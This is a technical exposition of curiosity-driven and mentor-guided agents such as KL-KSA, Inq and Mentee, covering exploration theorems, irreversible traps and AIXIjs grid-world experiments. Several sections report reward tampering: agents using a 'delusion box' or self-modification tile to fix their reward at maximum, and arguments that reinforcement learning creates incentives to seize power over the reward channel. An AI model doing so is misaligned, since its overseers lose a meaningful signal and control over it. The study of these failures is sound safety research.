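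Discounting does not make KL-KSA stop seeking information. It changes how the agent compares near gains with distant ones, but shrinking every plan's value by the same factor does not change how the plans rank. For example, a discounted KL-KSA that can only read the sensor or stay idle will read the sensor forever.

An approximation can introduce a threshold by accident. The limit-computable versions of KL-KSA guarantee only a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best. While the best achievable gain is below $\varepsilon$, every policy meets this guarantee, including staying idle, so these versions may stop exploring when the ideal agent would continue. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and one step of look-ahead, the best achievable gain falls below $\varepsilon$ after four agreeing readings.

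### Does information ever run out?

In a finite class of deterministic environments, the agent eventually has nothing left to learn from its actions. Whenever an action has a positive expected information gain, at least two of the remaining environments predict different percepts, so any result rules out at least one of them. An agent that starts with $K$ environments can therefore take at most $K-1$ informative actions. Under geometric discounting, it can't postpone these actions forever, because later gains are worth less.

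The expected gain can rise before it reaches zero. Suppose a lock has 1,024 equally likely combinations, and the agent can try one per step. The first try has an expected gain of only 0.011 bits, since it will almost certainly fail. Each failure leaves fewer combinations, so the next try has a higher expected gain. If the agent is unlucky enough to be left with two, the expected gain of the next try is a full bit. After that try, the agent knows the combination, and the expected gain drops to zero.

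An agent may always have something left to learn, even when the class of stochastic environments is finite. After $n$ agreeing readings, the odds on the sensor's bit are $9^n$ to 1, which is still finite, so some uncertainty remains. A percept can settle a question completely only if it has probability zero in some environment.

In the class of all computable environments, every action always has some expected information gain. For any history and any next action, the class contains environments with positive weight that match the whole history and then respond to that action in different ways. A program that first differs from the true environment at the next step, and needs 40 more bits to describe, might have a weight of about $2^{-40}$. The expected gain from testing it would be roughly $4 \times 10^{-11}$ bits. KL-KSA would carry out that test if every other plan offered less.

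### When every policy is equally good

If no policy has any expected gain, all of KL-KSA's policies tie at zero. Leike writes that the choice between equally good actions "is irrelevant and can be arbitrary". The choice doesn't affect the agent's value, but it matters to anyone else the agent affects, because the tie-breaking rule now determines everything the agent does.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau break ties lexicographically, so the agent takes the first tied action in a fixed order. After it had learned everything, such an agent would repeat the first action on its list forever. If it broke ties randomly, it would choose actions at random. A designer who wanted it to become inactive would have to add either a rule that prefers a null action or a penalty for acting, because the agent's utility function doesn't favor inactivity. The penalty could be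 tiny, since the tie is exact.

BayesExp and Inq don't have this problem, because they maximize reward when there is nothing to learn. Their rewards can also tie, as in Leike's indifference prior, but having nothing to learn does not cause those ties.

### How fast the gain declines

For an agent that reads the sensor at every step, the expected gain falls very fast. On average, the correct value's lead over the other grows by 0.8 per reading, so in a typical history the expected gain falls by a factor of $9^{0.8}$, or about 5.8, per reading. The average over all histories falls more slowly, because in a few of them contradictory readings keep the agent uncertain for longer. Under the agent's beliefs, the average gains from the first five readings are 0.531, 0.211, 0.120, 0.060 and 0.035 bits, and in the long run they fall by about 40% per reading.

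No such rate is known for the class of all computable environments. Leike considers concrete bounds on the time to near-optimal behavior "likely impossible" there, because the class is so large. Lattimore and colleagues point out that even in a finite class, learning is slowest when only one environment at a time differs from the mixture. The lock is an example, since each try tests a single combination.

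In the forum thread *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, Michael Cohen, one of Inq's designers, wrote that the information an agent expects to gain under its own policy goes to zero "pretty fast". A commenter objected that the theorem Cohen cited concerns only the limit. Cohen conceded that the theorem does not show a rate, but he expected the sum of the gains over the next $m$ steps, taken across all time steps, to be finite with probability 1. The gain would then be $o(1/t)$, meaning it shrinks faster than $1/t$.

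The first part of this argument holds for any prior with finite entropy. Each one-step gain appears in at most $m$ of the overlapping $m$-step totals, so the expected sum of those totals is at most $m$ times the usual bound, $\text{Ent}(w)/w(\mu)$.

The second part does not follow, because a sequence can have a finite sum and still contain rare large terms. Suppose a box reveals a new, independent bit at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent can predict the later bits with growing confidence. Let the expected gain be $1/k^2$ bits at step $2^k$ and zero at all other steps. The gains sum to 1.64 bits, but at step $2^{20}$ (about one million) the gain is 0.0025 bits, which is more than 2,600 times $1/t$. This ratio grows without limit at later powers of 2.

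The conclusion would follow if the gain never increased. Every gain between step $t/2$ and step $t$ would then be at least as large as the gain at step $t$, so $t/2$ times that gain could not exceed the sum of those gains. Because the total of all gains is finite, that sum goes to zero as $t$ grows, so $t$ times the gain would too. But gains sometimes increase, as when the sensor gives contradictory readings or the lock has fewer combinations left. A finite total still limits the number of large gains. If the total is 1.64 bits, the gain can exceed 0.001 bits at no more than 1,640 steps.

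The rate also depends on how often the agent explores. The next table shows when each agent takes its first five sensor readings if all five agree. BayesExp now uses a threshold of $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the figures for Inq are averages.

| Reading | KL-KSA | Inq | BayesExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | step 1 | step 2 | step 4 |
| Second | step 2 | step 7 | step 23 |
| Third | step 3 | step 40 | step 1,100 |
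| Fourth | step 4 | step 330 | step 83,000 |
| Fifth | step 5 | step 2,900 | step 6.7 million |

When a sensor reading has an expected gain of $g$, Inq waits about $1/g$ steps before taking it, and BayesExp waits until about step $1/g^2$. The gain still available from the sensor therefore shrinks roughly like $1/t$ for Inq and $1/\sqrt{t}$ for BayesExp, whereas for KL-KSA it shrinks exponentially.

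Cohen's remark concerned the gain the agent expects under its own policy, which for Inq is much smaller than the gain available. If reading the sensor would yield a gain of $g$ and Inq reads it with probability $g$, the expected gain is $g^2$. This falls roughly like $1/t^2$ and has a finite sum. The available gains have an infinite sum because, after the first reading, they equal Inq's reading probabilities, and Inq reads the sensor infinitely often. Inq's expected gain can therefore fall faster than $1/t$ even though the available gain does not.

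### Inq ends as a reward maximizer

As Inq's probability of exploring goes to zero, its behavior approaches that of an agent that only maximizes reward. It differs from AIXI at this stage because its predictions are accurate for every plan over any fixed number of steps, including plans it does not follow. In the sensor example, if the work earns a reward of 1 per step and reading the sensor earns none, Inq gives up less than 0.04% of its reward after four readings that agree.

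Inq's behavior then depends on what earns reward, including anything rewarded by mistake. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) warns that a reward which differs from the designers' true utility "even only rarely" can lead to very bad outcomes. The reward may be wrong in only one of every thousand situations that an agent encounters when acting at random. But if that situation gives more reward than any other, an agent that knows how to reach it will try to get there and stay.

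The way the reward reaches the agent may also be at fault. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that reinforcement learning gives an agent a dangerous incentive to gain power so that it can interfere with its own reward. Ring and Orseau model the simplest case with a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its percepts before they reach it. A reward maximizer can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.

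Ring and Orseau work out how sure the agent must be that the box exists. Let $p$ be its probability for this and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step, the agent needs to be 83% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be that sure.

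Inq's exploration removes the need for that assumption. If the agent can permanently set its reward to 1, the best achievable value is 1, and Inq's optimality theorem implies that its value approaches 1. Unless honest work also yields a reward of nearly 1, Inq must end up using the box almost all the time. This inference assumes that the box stays within reach and that the theorem's other conditions hold. AIXI might never use the box if its prior kept it from testing it.

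In a demonstration from *AIXIjs*, a Bayesian reward maximizer was searching a maze for a source of reward when a tile that would let it modify itself came within its planning horizon. The agent went straight to the tile. After that, every percept carried the maximum reward, so every action was equally good and the agent stopped doing anything useful.

Making the agent uncertain about its goal may not prevent such problems. In the thread, Cohen argued that uncertainty about its utility function makes an agent more cautious only if the agent expects to learn more about that function. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.6 to one utility function and 0.4 to another, and believes that no future observation could help it decide between them. It still has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, but it just maximizes the weighted average of the two. Cohen added that, on one reading of this argument, the agent would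 need a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it stopped gaining much information.

### Can an agent fake knowledge?

A knowledge-seeking agent has no reward to tamper with, and it would learn nothing by planting information it already knows in its environment. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau was "not 100% sure", but thought knowledge-seeking might be the only nontrivial goal whose success an agent cannot fake.

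If KL-KSA programs the delusion box to show 1, every environment in which the box works predicts a 1 with certainty, so the percept has no expected gain. A real sensor reading always has some, even if it is only $7 \times 10^{-10}$ bits. KL-KSA chooses the larger expected gain however small both are, which is why it keeps reading a nearly exhausted sensor and also why it doesn't replace the sensor with a fake.

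KL-KSA might still use the box for a while if it was unsure what the box did, because it would learn something by testing it. If there were nothing left to learn, KL-KSA would be indifferent between real and faked percepts.

Ring and Orseau give a less general, informal argument about the earlier Square agent in deterministic environments. They argue that a version of the agent that already knows the true environment would not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning agent to behave similarly. By contrast, their prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for each correct prediction, programs the box to show something easy to predict.

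Other measures of knowledge that count only disagreement between environments, such as the variance part of the Square utility, also have KL-KSA's protection. A measure that also counts noise lacks this protection, so Shannon-KSA still gets at least 0.469 bits of utility from every reading after it has learned the sensor's bit, and it can get more by connecting its input to a noisier source.

Orseau's claim also assumes that the agent's memory is safe, as it is in the standard model, where the memory lies outside the environment. If the agent could erase its record of the sensor readings, it could learn the same bit repeatedly. An agent designed to total its one-step gains could score 0.531 bits after each erasure, but one designed to compare its beliefs at the end of a plan with those at the beginning would gain nothing from the repetition. Ring and Orseau consider agents whose code the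 environment can change, and report that the risk of dying makes the knowledge-seeking agent "somewhat more timorous" but otherwise leaves its behavior as they had predicted. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent would generally have difficulty noticing changes to its memory.

### Does the agent return to neglected sources?

Orseau expected KL-KSA to leave a source of information and return to it later. The agent does this when it has two independent sensors that are each 90% accurate, alternating between them as long as each sensor keeps giving the same reading.

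The convergence theorem supports this more generally. Under geometric discounting, the best available gain goes to zero. The agent therefore cannot forever neglect a source that it can still reach and that keeps providing a fixed positive gain, because then the best available gain would not go to zero.

However, the agent divides its time unequally between the sensors. If one sensor is 90% accurate and the other 60%, each reading of the first typically reduces the gain from reading it again by a factor of 5.8, while each reading of the second reduces its gain by a factor of only 1.08. An agent that always takes the larger gain keeps the two gains roughly equal, so in the long run it reads the worse sensor about 22 times for each reading of the better one.

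The agent can also wait a very long time before it returns. Suppose it has read a 90% accurate sensor once and then finds a million cards, each with an unknown bit printed on it. Each card gives 1 bit of information, and another sensor reading gives only 0.211 bits on average, so the agent turns over all million cards before it reads the sensor again.

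## Irreversible actions and the cost of exploring everything

An agent can go back to using a sensor it has neglected, but destroying a sensor is irreversible. Two results about irreversible actions seem to conflict. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2013 that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In 2020, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proved that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will be destroyed or incapacitated if its environment is dangerous enough.

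### Why KL-KSA avoids the traps it expects

KL-KSA values a plan by how much the predictions of plausible environments diverge from the mixture's. Suppose all of these environments predict the same blank percept forever once the agent steps into a pit. The mixture then predicts it too, so every divergence is zero and any plan that starts with the pit is worth 0 bits. The agent reads the earlier sensor instead because that is worth more. Entering the pit later would still prevent it from learning anything elsewhere, so it stays out while it has anything left to learn.

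This reasoning covers only traps that end learning. A room that locks behind the agent and never gives any reward is a trap for a reward maximizer. But if the room holds 100 unread cards, each worth 1 bit, KL-KSA with a discount factor of 0.9 values the room at almost 10 bits and would prefer it to a source worth 5 bits. A room with an unchanging view is a trap for KL-KSA, even if it gives a reward of 1 forever.

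Avoiding a loss of information is also different from avoiding harm to others. Suppose a tank holds a fish. Playing a tone reveals one unknown bit about how the fish reacts. Adding a chemical reveals another bit but kills the fish, and after that playing the tone reveals nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, playing the tone first is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 bits, while adding the chemical first is worth only 1 bit. KL-KSA therefore plays the tone and then adds the chemical. It delays killing the fish only because it can still learn from the fish's reaction to the tone. If it already knew that reaction, it would add the chemical at once.

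### The destruction-or-incapacitation theorem

The theorem concerns events, where an event is any set of infinite histories, such as those in which something destroys the agent. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to cause it. More precisely, some kind of situation must recur infinitely often, and an algorithm must be able to recognize it from the history. There must also be a computable policy, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that following the policy for $k$ steps from that situation causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the event "becomes inaccessible".

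The theorem also requires the No Heaven Assumption, which rules out values approaching 1 in the true environment. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, if the environment alternates between ten rewards of 1 and ten rewards of 0, the value under a discount factor of 0.9 never exceeds 0.75. The delusion box would violate the assumption.

Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, then for any event $E$, with probability 1,

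$$E \text{ happens or } E \text{ becomes inaccessible.}$$

The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. The event happens, or the opportunities to cause it stop making up a positive share of all time steps.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gets its title from taking $E$ to be the agent's destruction. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, the paper calls the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. The paper compares this to mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction. Catt summarizes the result as "essentially it will die".

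That summary is too strong for some cases. If someone builds a fence around the only cliff, falling off it becomes inaccessible, but the agent has lost little. An event also counts as inaccessible if its probability shrinks toward zero with each attempt. Suppose the first attempt is fatal with probability 1/4, and the risk halves with each later attempt. The agent can then make infinitely many attempts and still have a 58% chance of surviving them all.

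The theorem covers every event, including harm to others. Under the No Heaven Assumption, an asymptotically optimal agent that keeps getting opportunities to kill a bystander eventually does so.

### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent repeats every possible test infinitely often. Suppose the agent passes a red button infinitely often but presses it only three times. Another environment could behave exactly like the true one until the fourth press and then give a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, so the agent's guarantee must hold there too.

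Until a fourth press, both environments give every percept the same probability. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both and never presses the button again. By the No Heaven Assumption, the agent's value eventually stays below 1 by some fixed amount. But whenever it passes the button in the imagined environment, pressing it would have a value of 1, so the gap never closes. This contradicts strong optimality. The same argument works for any finite number of presses, so the agent must press the button infinitely often.

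Induction extends this to plans of any length. If the agent carries out the first $m-1$ steps of a plan infinitely often, the imagined reward can depend on the next step, so the agent must take that step infinitely often too. This is the paper's "Try Everything" lemma.

Now suppose each attempt at the plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent. The agent's chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $0.99^n$, which is below 1% after 500 attempts and approaches zero as $n$ grows. A weakly optimal agent can have occasional gaps in value, so the argument requires situations that make up a positive share of all steps.

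The construction resembles the dogmatic prior, under which the risk of hell kept AIXI from testing at all. Here, the possibility of heaven forces the agent to keep testing. The proof depends on a class that contains, for every number of attempts, an environment where heaven is reached after that many. If the agent could rule out buttons that change their behavior, it might need to press each one only a few times.

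The theorem gives no rate, and an event that has probability 1 can take a very long time to happen. Suppose an agent tries a risky action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it. If it kept surviving, it would try the action infinitely often, so it is eventually destroyed with probability 1. But it has about an 87% chance of surviving the first million steps, and about a 10% chance of surviving the first $10^{100}$.

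### How the two results fit together

An agent can avoid every trap it recognizes and still fall into one while testing whether an action is safe. The result about KL-KSA covers only the traps that the agent already expects. The theorem about asymptotic optimality applies to agents that must keep testing actions whose danger they cannot rule out.

KL-KSA does not maximize reward, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but its avoidance of traps has a similar limit. In the class of all computable environments, it can never be completely certain that a pit is a trap that would end all learning, so near-certainty may delay the test until late but does not prevent it.

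BayesExp ignores lost reward during its bursts of exploration. Leike and Hutter object that it has to take exploratory actions even when it knows they are very likely to lose a great deal of reward or be dangerous. For example, it eventually chooses $\beta$ over the safe $\alpha$.

AIXI may avoid this fate because it can stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the prior probability that this step never comes is one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has a value of at least 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries the action again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Trying it again would then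 have a value of at most 0.455, which is less than the safe 0.5, so the agent has no reason to do so.

Earlier work treated this as a defect, since the action might start yielding reward at step 101. The paper calls it reasonable, given the theorem. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although he worried that he might be missing an enormous opportunity.

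### Why an agent in a trap still counts as optimal

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent's value with the best value still achievable from its present history:

$$V^*_\mu(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h) \to 0$$

Both terms depend on the same history $h$, including any disaster in it. If $\beta$ has led to a reward of 0 forever, both are 0, so the agent is optimal from then on.

Regret, by contrast, compares the agent's total reward with what a better policy would have earned from the start. If the agent chooses $\beta$ at the first step and $\alpha$ would have given 0.5 per step, its regret is 500 after 1,000 steps and 500,000 after a million. Leike connects asymptotic optimality to low regret only for environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

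Leike and Hutter therefore doubted that weak asymptotic optimality was a good criterion, because an agent can satisfy it by entering a trap where the best policy is simple and the rewards are low. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent isn't told which is which. No agent can guarantee low regret here without help or prior knowledge, yet an agent that enters Hell is still asymptotically optimal.

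### Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor

Michael Cohen summed up the practical lesson in a forum post, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." Cohen recommends leaving exploration to a person or another trusted entity. Mentee, the agent the paper proposes, maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs and lets a mentor choose the action when it needs to explore. The mentor may be a human or an existing program, and doesn't have to be good at earning reward.

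Mentee starts with one prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. Both have finite entropy and give positive weight to the truth. It updates its beliefs about the environment at every step, but its beliefs about the mentor only when the mentor acts. At each step, the probability that it defers is

$$\sum_{m \ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\,V_{\text{IG}}(m,k)\Big\}$$

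Here $V_{\text{IG}}(m,k)$ is the information about the environment and the mentor that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of the mentor's actions. The formula closely resembles Inq's, except that Inq calculates the gain from the most informative plan, while Mentee calculates it from what it thinks the mentor would do.

With a bounded horizon, the paper proves two results. The probability of deferring goes to zero with probability 1, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's:

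$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\text{Mentee}}_\mu(h_t) - V^{\text{mentor}}_\mu(h_t)\big] \ge 0$$

where $h_t$ is the history at step $t$. The probability of deferring goes to zero for the same reason as Inq's probability of exploring. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn. It also learns to predict the results of its own policy. Since it chooses the policy with the higher predicted value, it cannot keep choosing one that is clearly worse than the mentor's.

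Mentee gives up the guarantee that it will approach the best achievable value. Its prior also keeps its influence over whatever the mentor avoids. In the choice between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, suppose Mentee thinks the mentor is equally likely to be someone who always chooses $\alpha$ or someone who always chooses $\beta$. It expects to gain about 1.04 bits from watching one action, 1 bit about the mentor and 0.04 about the environment. With $\eta = 1$, the one-step term alone makes it defer with probability 1/2. If the mentor chooses $\alpha$, Mentee then knows the mentor's policy and expects no further information from deferring. If it is 99% sure that $\beta$ is bad, it will choose $\alpha$ forever and never learn whether $\beta$ is bad.

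An optimistic prior is more dangerous. If Mentee assigns 99% probability to $\beta$ giving a reward of 1 forever, it chooses $\beta$ on its own, even after seeing the mentor choose $\alpha$. If $\beta$ is actually the trap, Mentee falls into it while trying to earn reward, not while exploring. The paper acknowledges that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and only if the mentor is safe. The guarantee about Mentee's value still holds inside the trap because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from the same position and would also earn nothing.

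An earlier agent by Kosoy (2019) takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. This rule would prevent the mistake with $\beta$, but it requires a finite number of states that the agent can recognize when they recur, and a general environment may not meet this requirement.

### Mentee in a grid with traps

Catt tested Mentee against Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its mentor in a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received −30 at every later step. On average, one step in a trap cancelled out the reward from 40 steps at a dispenser.

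The agents did not know the layout and initially considered each cell equally likely to be an empty space, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. They looked six steps ahead with an approximate tree search. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and the other three agents. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's probability of deferring fell slowly, and it was sometimes slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

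The published averages come from one random seed, though *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* reports similar results for several others. The experiment shows that Mentee can perform well with safe but aimless guidance. It is less informative about how Mentee's rule for deferring compares with other rules, because none of the other agents had a mentor who knew where the traps were.

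### Successors from 2025 and 2026

The closest successor is the Golden Handcuffs agent of Ebtekar and Cohen, which also defers to mentors but has a pessimistic prior that makes it avoid unprecedented events. With enough pessimism, it would not make the mistake with $\beta$ unless a mentor had made it first.

This agent explores on a fixed schedule, whereas Mentee uses information gain to decide when to explore. At step $t$, it starts a period of mentor control with probability $t^{-1/3}$, lasting $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, mentors control the agent about 19% of the time around step one million and 3% around step one billion. The fixed schedule makes it possible to prove a rate, which Mentee's theorems do not give. The agent's value is close to or above the best mentor's at all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. Ignoring constants, that leaves about a million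 exceptions in the first billion steps. This comparison also starts from the agent's present history, so protection against disasters must come from the separate safety theorem.

The expected number of steps at which pessimism makes the agent hand over control is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

where $-L$ is the worst reward that the prior allows. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w(\mu) = 2^{-10}$, the limit is about 69,000 steps for $L = 999$ and 74 billion for $L = 2^{30}$. Greater pessimism covers more kinds of disaster but may require far more of the mentors' time. The mentors must also avoid causing disasters themselves, even when they take over in situations that other policies created.

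Plaut and colleagues chose a narrower class of environments and a stricter standard. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process that may have infinitely many states and irreversible transitions. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so the losses from an early disaster keep counting against it. The agent takes the action an ordinary learning algorithm proposes if the mentor has demonstrated that action in a state close to the current one, and otherwise asks for help. They prove that both its regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero.

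This guarantee relies on "local generalization", the assumption that what is safe in one state is probably safe in a similar one. The agent must be able to measure similarity, and the mentor's policy must belong to a class that is simple enough to learn. The number of requests grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a state. If we ignore constants, that is about 32,000 requests in a million steps when $n = 1$ and about 530,000 when $n = 10$.

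Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent that has no mentor. The agent may abstain from acting when an input looks unfamiliar, but it needs to start with a policy that already works well on familiar inputs.

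## Experiments in grid worlds and with learned models

No computer can run KL-KSA or Inq on the class of all computable environments, so researchers keep the agents' definitions and test them on smaller classes. A laptop can run both agents on a list of a hundred environments. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter reported in 2013 that KL-KSA behaved as they expected in a variety of toy experiments. Aslanides and colleagues give more detailed results in *AIXIjs*, software that runs the agents in a web browser, and in the accompanying paper. Larger problems need a neural network in place of the list, and the agent can then only estimate its information gain.

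### A small class and a sampled search

The test environments are square grids of tiles. A tile can be empty, a wall, or a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with a fixed probability. The agent can move in four directions or stand still. It loses 1 for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It observes four bits, which show which neighboring tiles are walls. Only the reward distinguishes a dispenser from an empty tile, so an agent that gets no reward on a tile can't be sure the tile is empty.

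Even this small world has too many versions to list. A 6 × 6 grid with only empty tiles and walls has $2^{36}$ possible layouts, or about 70 billion. *AIXIjs* uses two simpler models:

- In the location model, the agent knows the maze and the dispenser's payout probability but not where the dispenser is. The class contains one environment for each open tile, all with equal prior weight. The first reward reveals the location, and every other environment's weight drops to zero.
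- In the tile model, which the thesis calls the Dirichlet model, the agent learns about each tile separately. It has to discover the walls, the number of dispensers and how often they pay. After $n$ visits to an empty tile, it gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ to the tile being empty. Finding one dispenser tells it nothing about the other tiles.

Aslanides also considered a class in which the agent knows everything except its own starting position. The agent works out its position from the surrounding walls within a few steps and then has nothing left to learn. If the dispenser is beyond its planning horizon at that point, the agent never finds it.

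The location model uses a list of environments, so the agent can compute its beliefs exactly with a short application of Bayes' rule. Planning is harder because, with five actions and two possible percepts after each (a reward or none), a six-step plan has $10^6$ branches. The software uses Monte Carlo tree search to sample 600 of these futures per decision. For each sample, it draws an environment according to the agent's current weights, simulates six steps in it, and updates the agent's beliefs after every simulated percept. It restores the original beliefs before the next sample.

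Within a simulation, the search chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average utility of earlier samples that took action $a$ after history $h$, $m$ is the planning horizon, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest possible utilities of one step. $T$ is the number of times the search has reached a history or tried an action there. The first term favors actions with high average utility so far, the second favors actions with few samples, and the constant $C$ sets the balance between them.

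The six-step limit makes the agents much more short-sighted than their discounting implies. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the next six steps carry only 6% of the discount weight, and it takes 299 steps to reach 95%. BayesExp and Thompson sampling are supposed to commit to a policy for a full effective horizon, but in these tests they commit for only one planning horizon.

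Poor planning can make an agent seem to have learned poorly. *AIXIjs* tested an agent that already knew the true environment. It still earned less reward than the best policy, partly because its search used samples on plans such as "left, right, left, right". With very few samples, the agent never found the dispenser. In another test, Aslanides and colleagues found that a Bayesian reward maximizer did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it gave one 75% of the time. They suggest that the agent ruled out tiles so quickly that its short plans had trouble reaching the tiles where the dispenser could still be.

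### How much of the maze the knowledge seekers explored

The main comparison used a 10 × 10 maze with one dispenser that paid with probability 0.75. Each agent had 200 steps, and *AIXIjs* reports the average share of reachable tiles visited over 50 runs, plus or minus one standard deviation:

| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.93 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
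| Shannon-KSA | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

In the location model, KL-KSA has a modest lead over Square-KSA of 11 percentage points, or about 2.3 standard errors. In the tile model, KL-KSA leads Shannon-KSA by 26 points, or about 18 standard errors.

For a maze with 64 open tiles, the location model gives KL-KSA an initial expected information gain of 0.079 bits for stepping onto an unvisited tile. If the agent gets no reward, the expected gain from another step on the same tile is only 0.026 bits, so it moves to the next unvisited tile. Shannon-KSA also moves to new tiles at first, because an unvisited tile has an entropy of 0.092 bits.

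Finding the dispenser removes all 6 bits of uncertainty about its location, so every action is then worth zero to KL-KSA. The software breaks ties at random, so KL-KSA wanders around the maze, while Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stay at the dispenser. It is now the only source of noise, and Shannon-KSA earns 0.811 bits per step there. Much of KL-KSA's lead may therefore come from its random walk. The share of tiles visited is also a poor measure of knowledge, because an agent that finds the dispenser on its tenth step knows everything about its environment without having visited most of it.

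In the tile model, KL-KSA keeps exploring after it finds the dispenser, because the rest of the maze is still unexplored. After 100 steps, it had visited over 90% of the reachable tiles on average. In a run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, it found the dispenser within 36 steps and moved on, because its utility does not depend on reward.

Noise explains only part of Shannon-KSA's low score in the tile model. The search requires the highest possible utility, $\beta$, but Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit, so the programmer has to guess. If the guess is too low, the search favors rare percepts with enormous utilities. If it is too high, the first term of the search formula barely differs between actions, and the search samples them nearly evenly. *AIXIjs* attributes Square-KSA's better result to its bounded utility, which avoids this problem.

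KL-KSA, the agent that explored best (98.8%), was maximizing an approximation of information gain. Calculating the exact entropy of its beliefs about all tiles together would take too long, so the software takes the probability that each tile is a dispenser, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the result. If there are two tiles, each with probability 1/2, this entropy starts at 1 bit. After an unrewarded visit to the first tile, the probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2, and the entropy falls to 0.971 bits. An unrewarded visit to the second tile then brings both probabilities to 1/3, and the entropy returns to 1 bit. The measured gains add up to zero, even though the agent learned something on both visits.

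### Noise, reward and a dogmatic prior

*AIXIjs* tested the attraction to noise by placing a tile that produced random percepts next to the agent's starting position. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stayed with it and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored the maze normally. The test confirms that the weakness exists, but because the noise source was built for the purpose, the result doesn't show how often ordinary noise would have the same effect.

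An attraction to noise can also increase an agent's reward by accident. In the maze with one dispenser, the only source of noise is also the only source of reward. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA earned more reward there than a Bayesian reward maximizer with the same prior, horizon and number of samples. *AIXIjs* calls this result an enigma, since the reward maximizer should set an upper bound for agents with the same beliefs. Giving the reward maximizer's search 2,000 samples instead of 600 didn't help, and *AIXIjs* describes a bug as implausible. However, the upper bound applies only to an agent that plans over the full 200-step task. An agent that looks six steps ahead can fall short of it even if the code is correct.

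In the demonstration of a dogmatic prior, the reward maximizer started in a corner of a maze and believed with 99% probability that the neighboring tiles were traps, which would give it a penalty of 5 per step forever. The penalty for waiting in the corner was 1 per step. The maze contained no traps, but the agent waited in the corner for the whole simulation and never earned a reward.

The agent never tested its belief because the expected return from testing was lower than from waiting. Over six steps, waiting gives a return of −6. The agent believed that testing had a 99% chance of leading to a trap, which would give −30. Even if the other 1% led to a reward of 100 at every step, the expected return from testing would be only 0.99 × −30 + 0.01 × 600 = −23.7. More samples would only have made the agent more certain of its choice.

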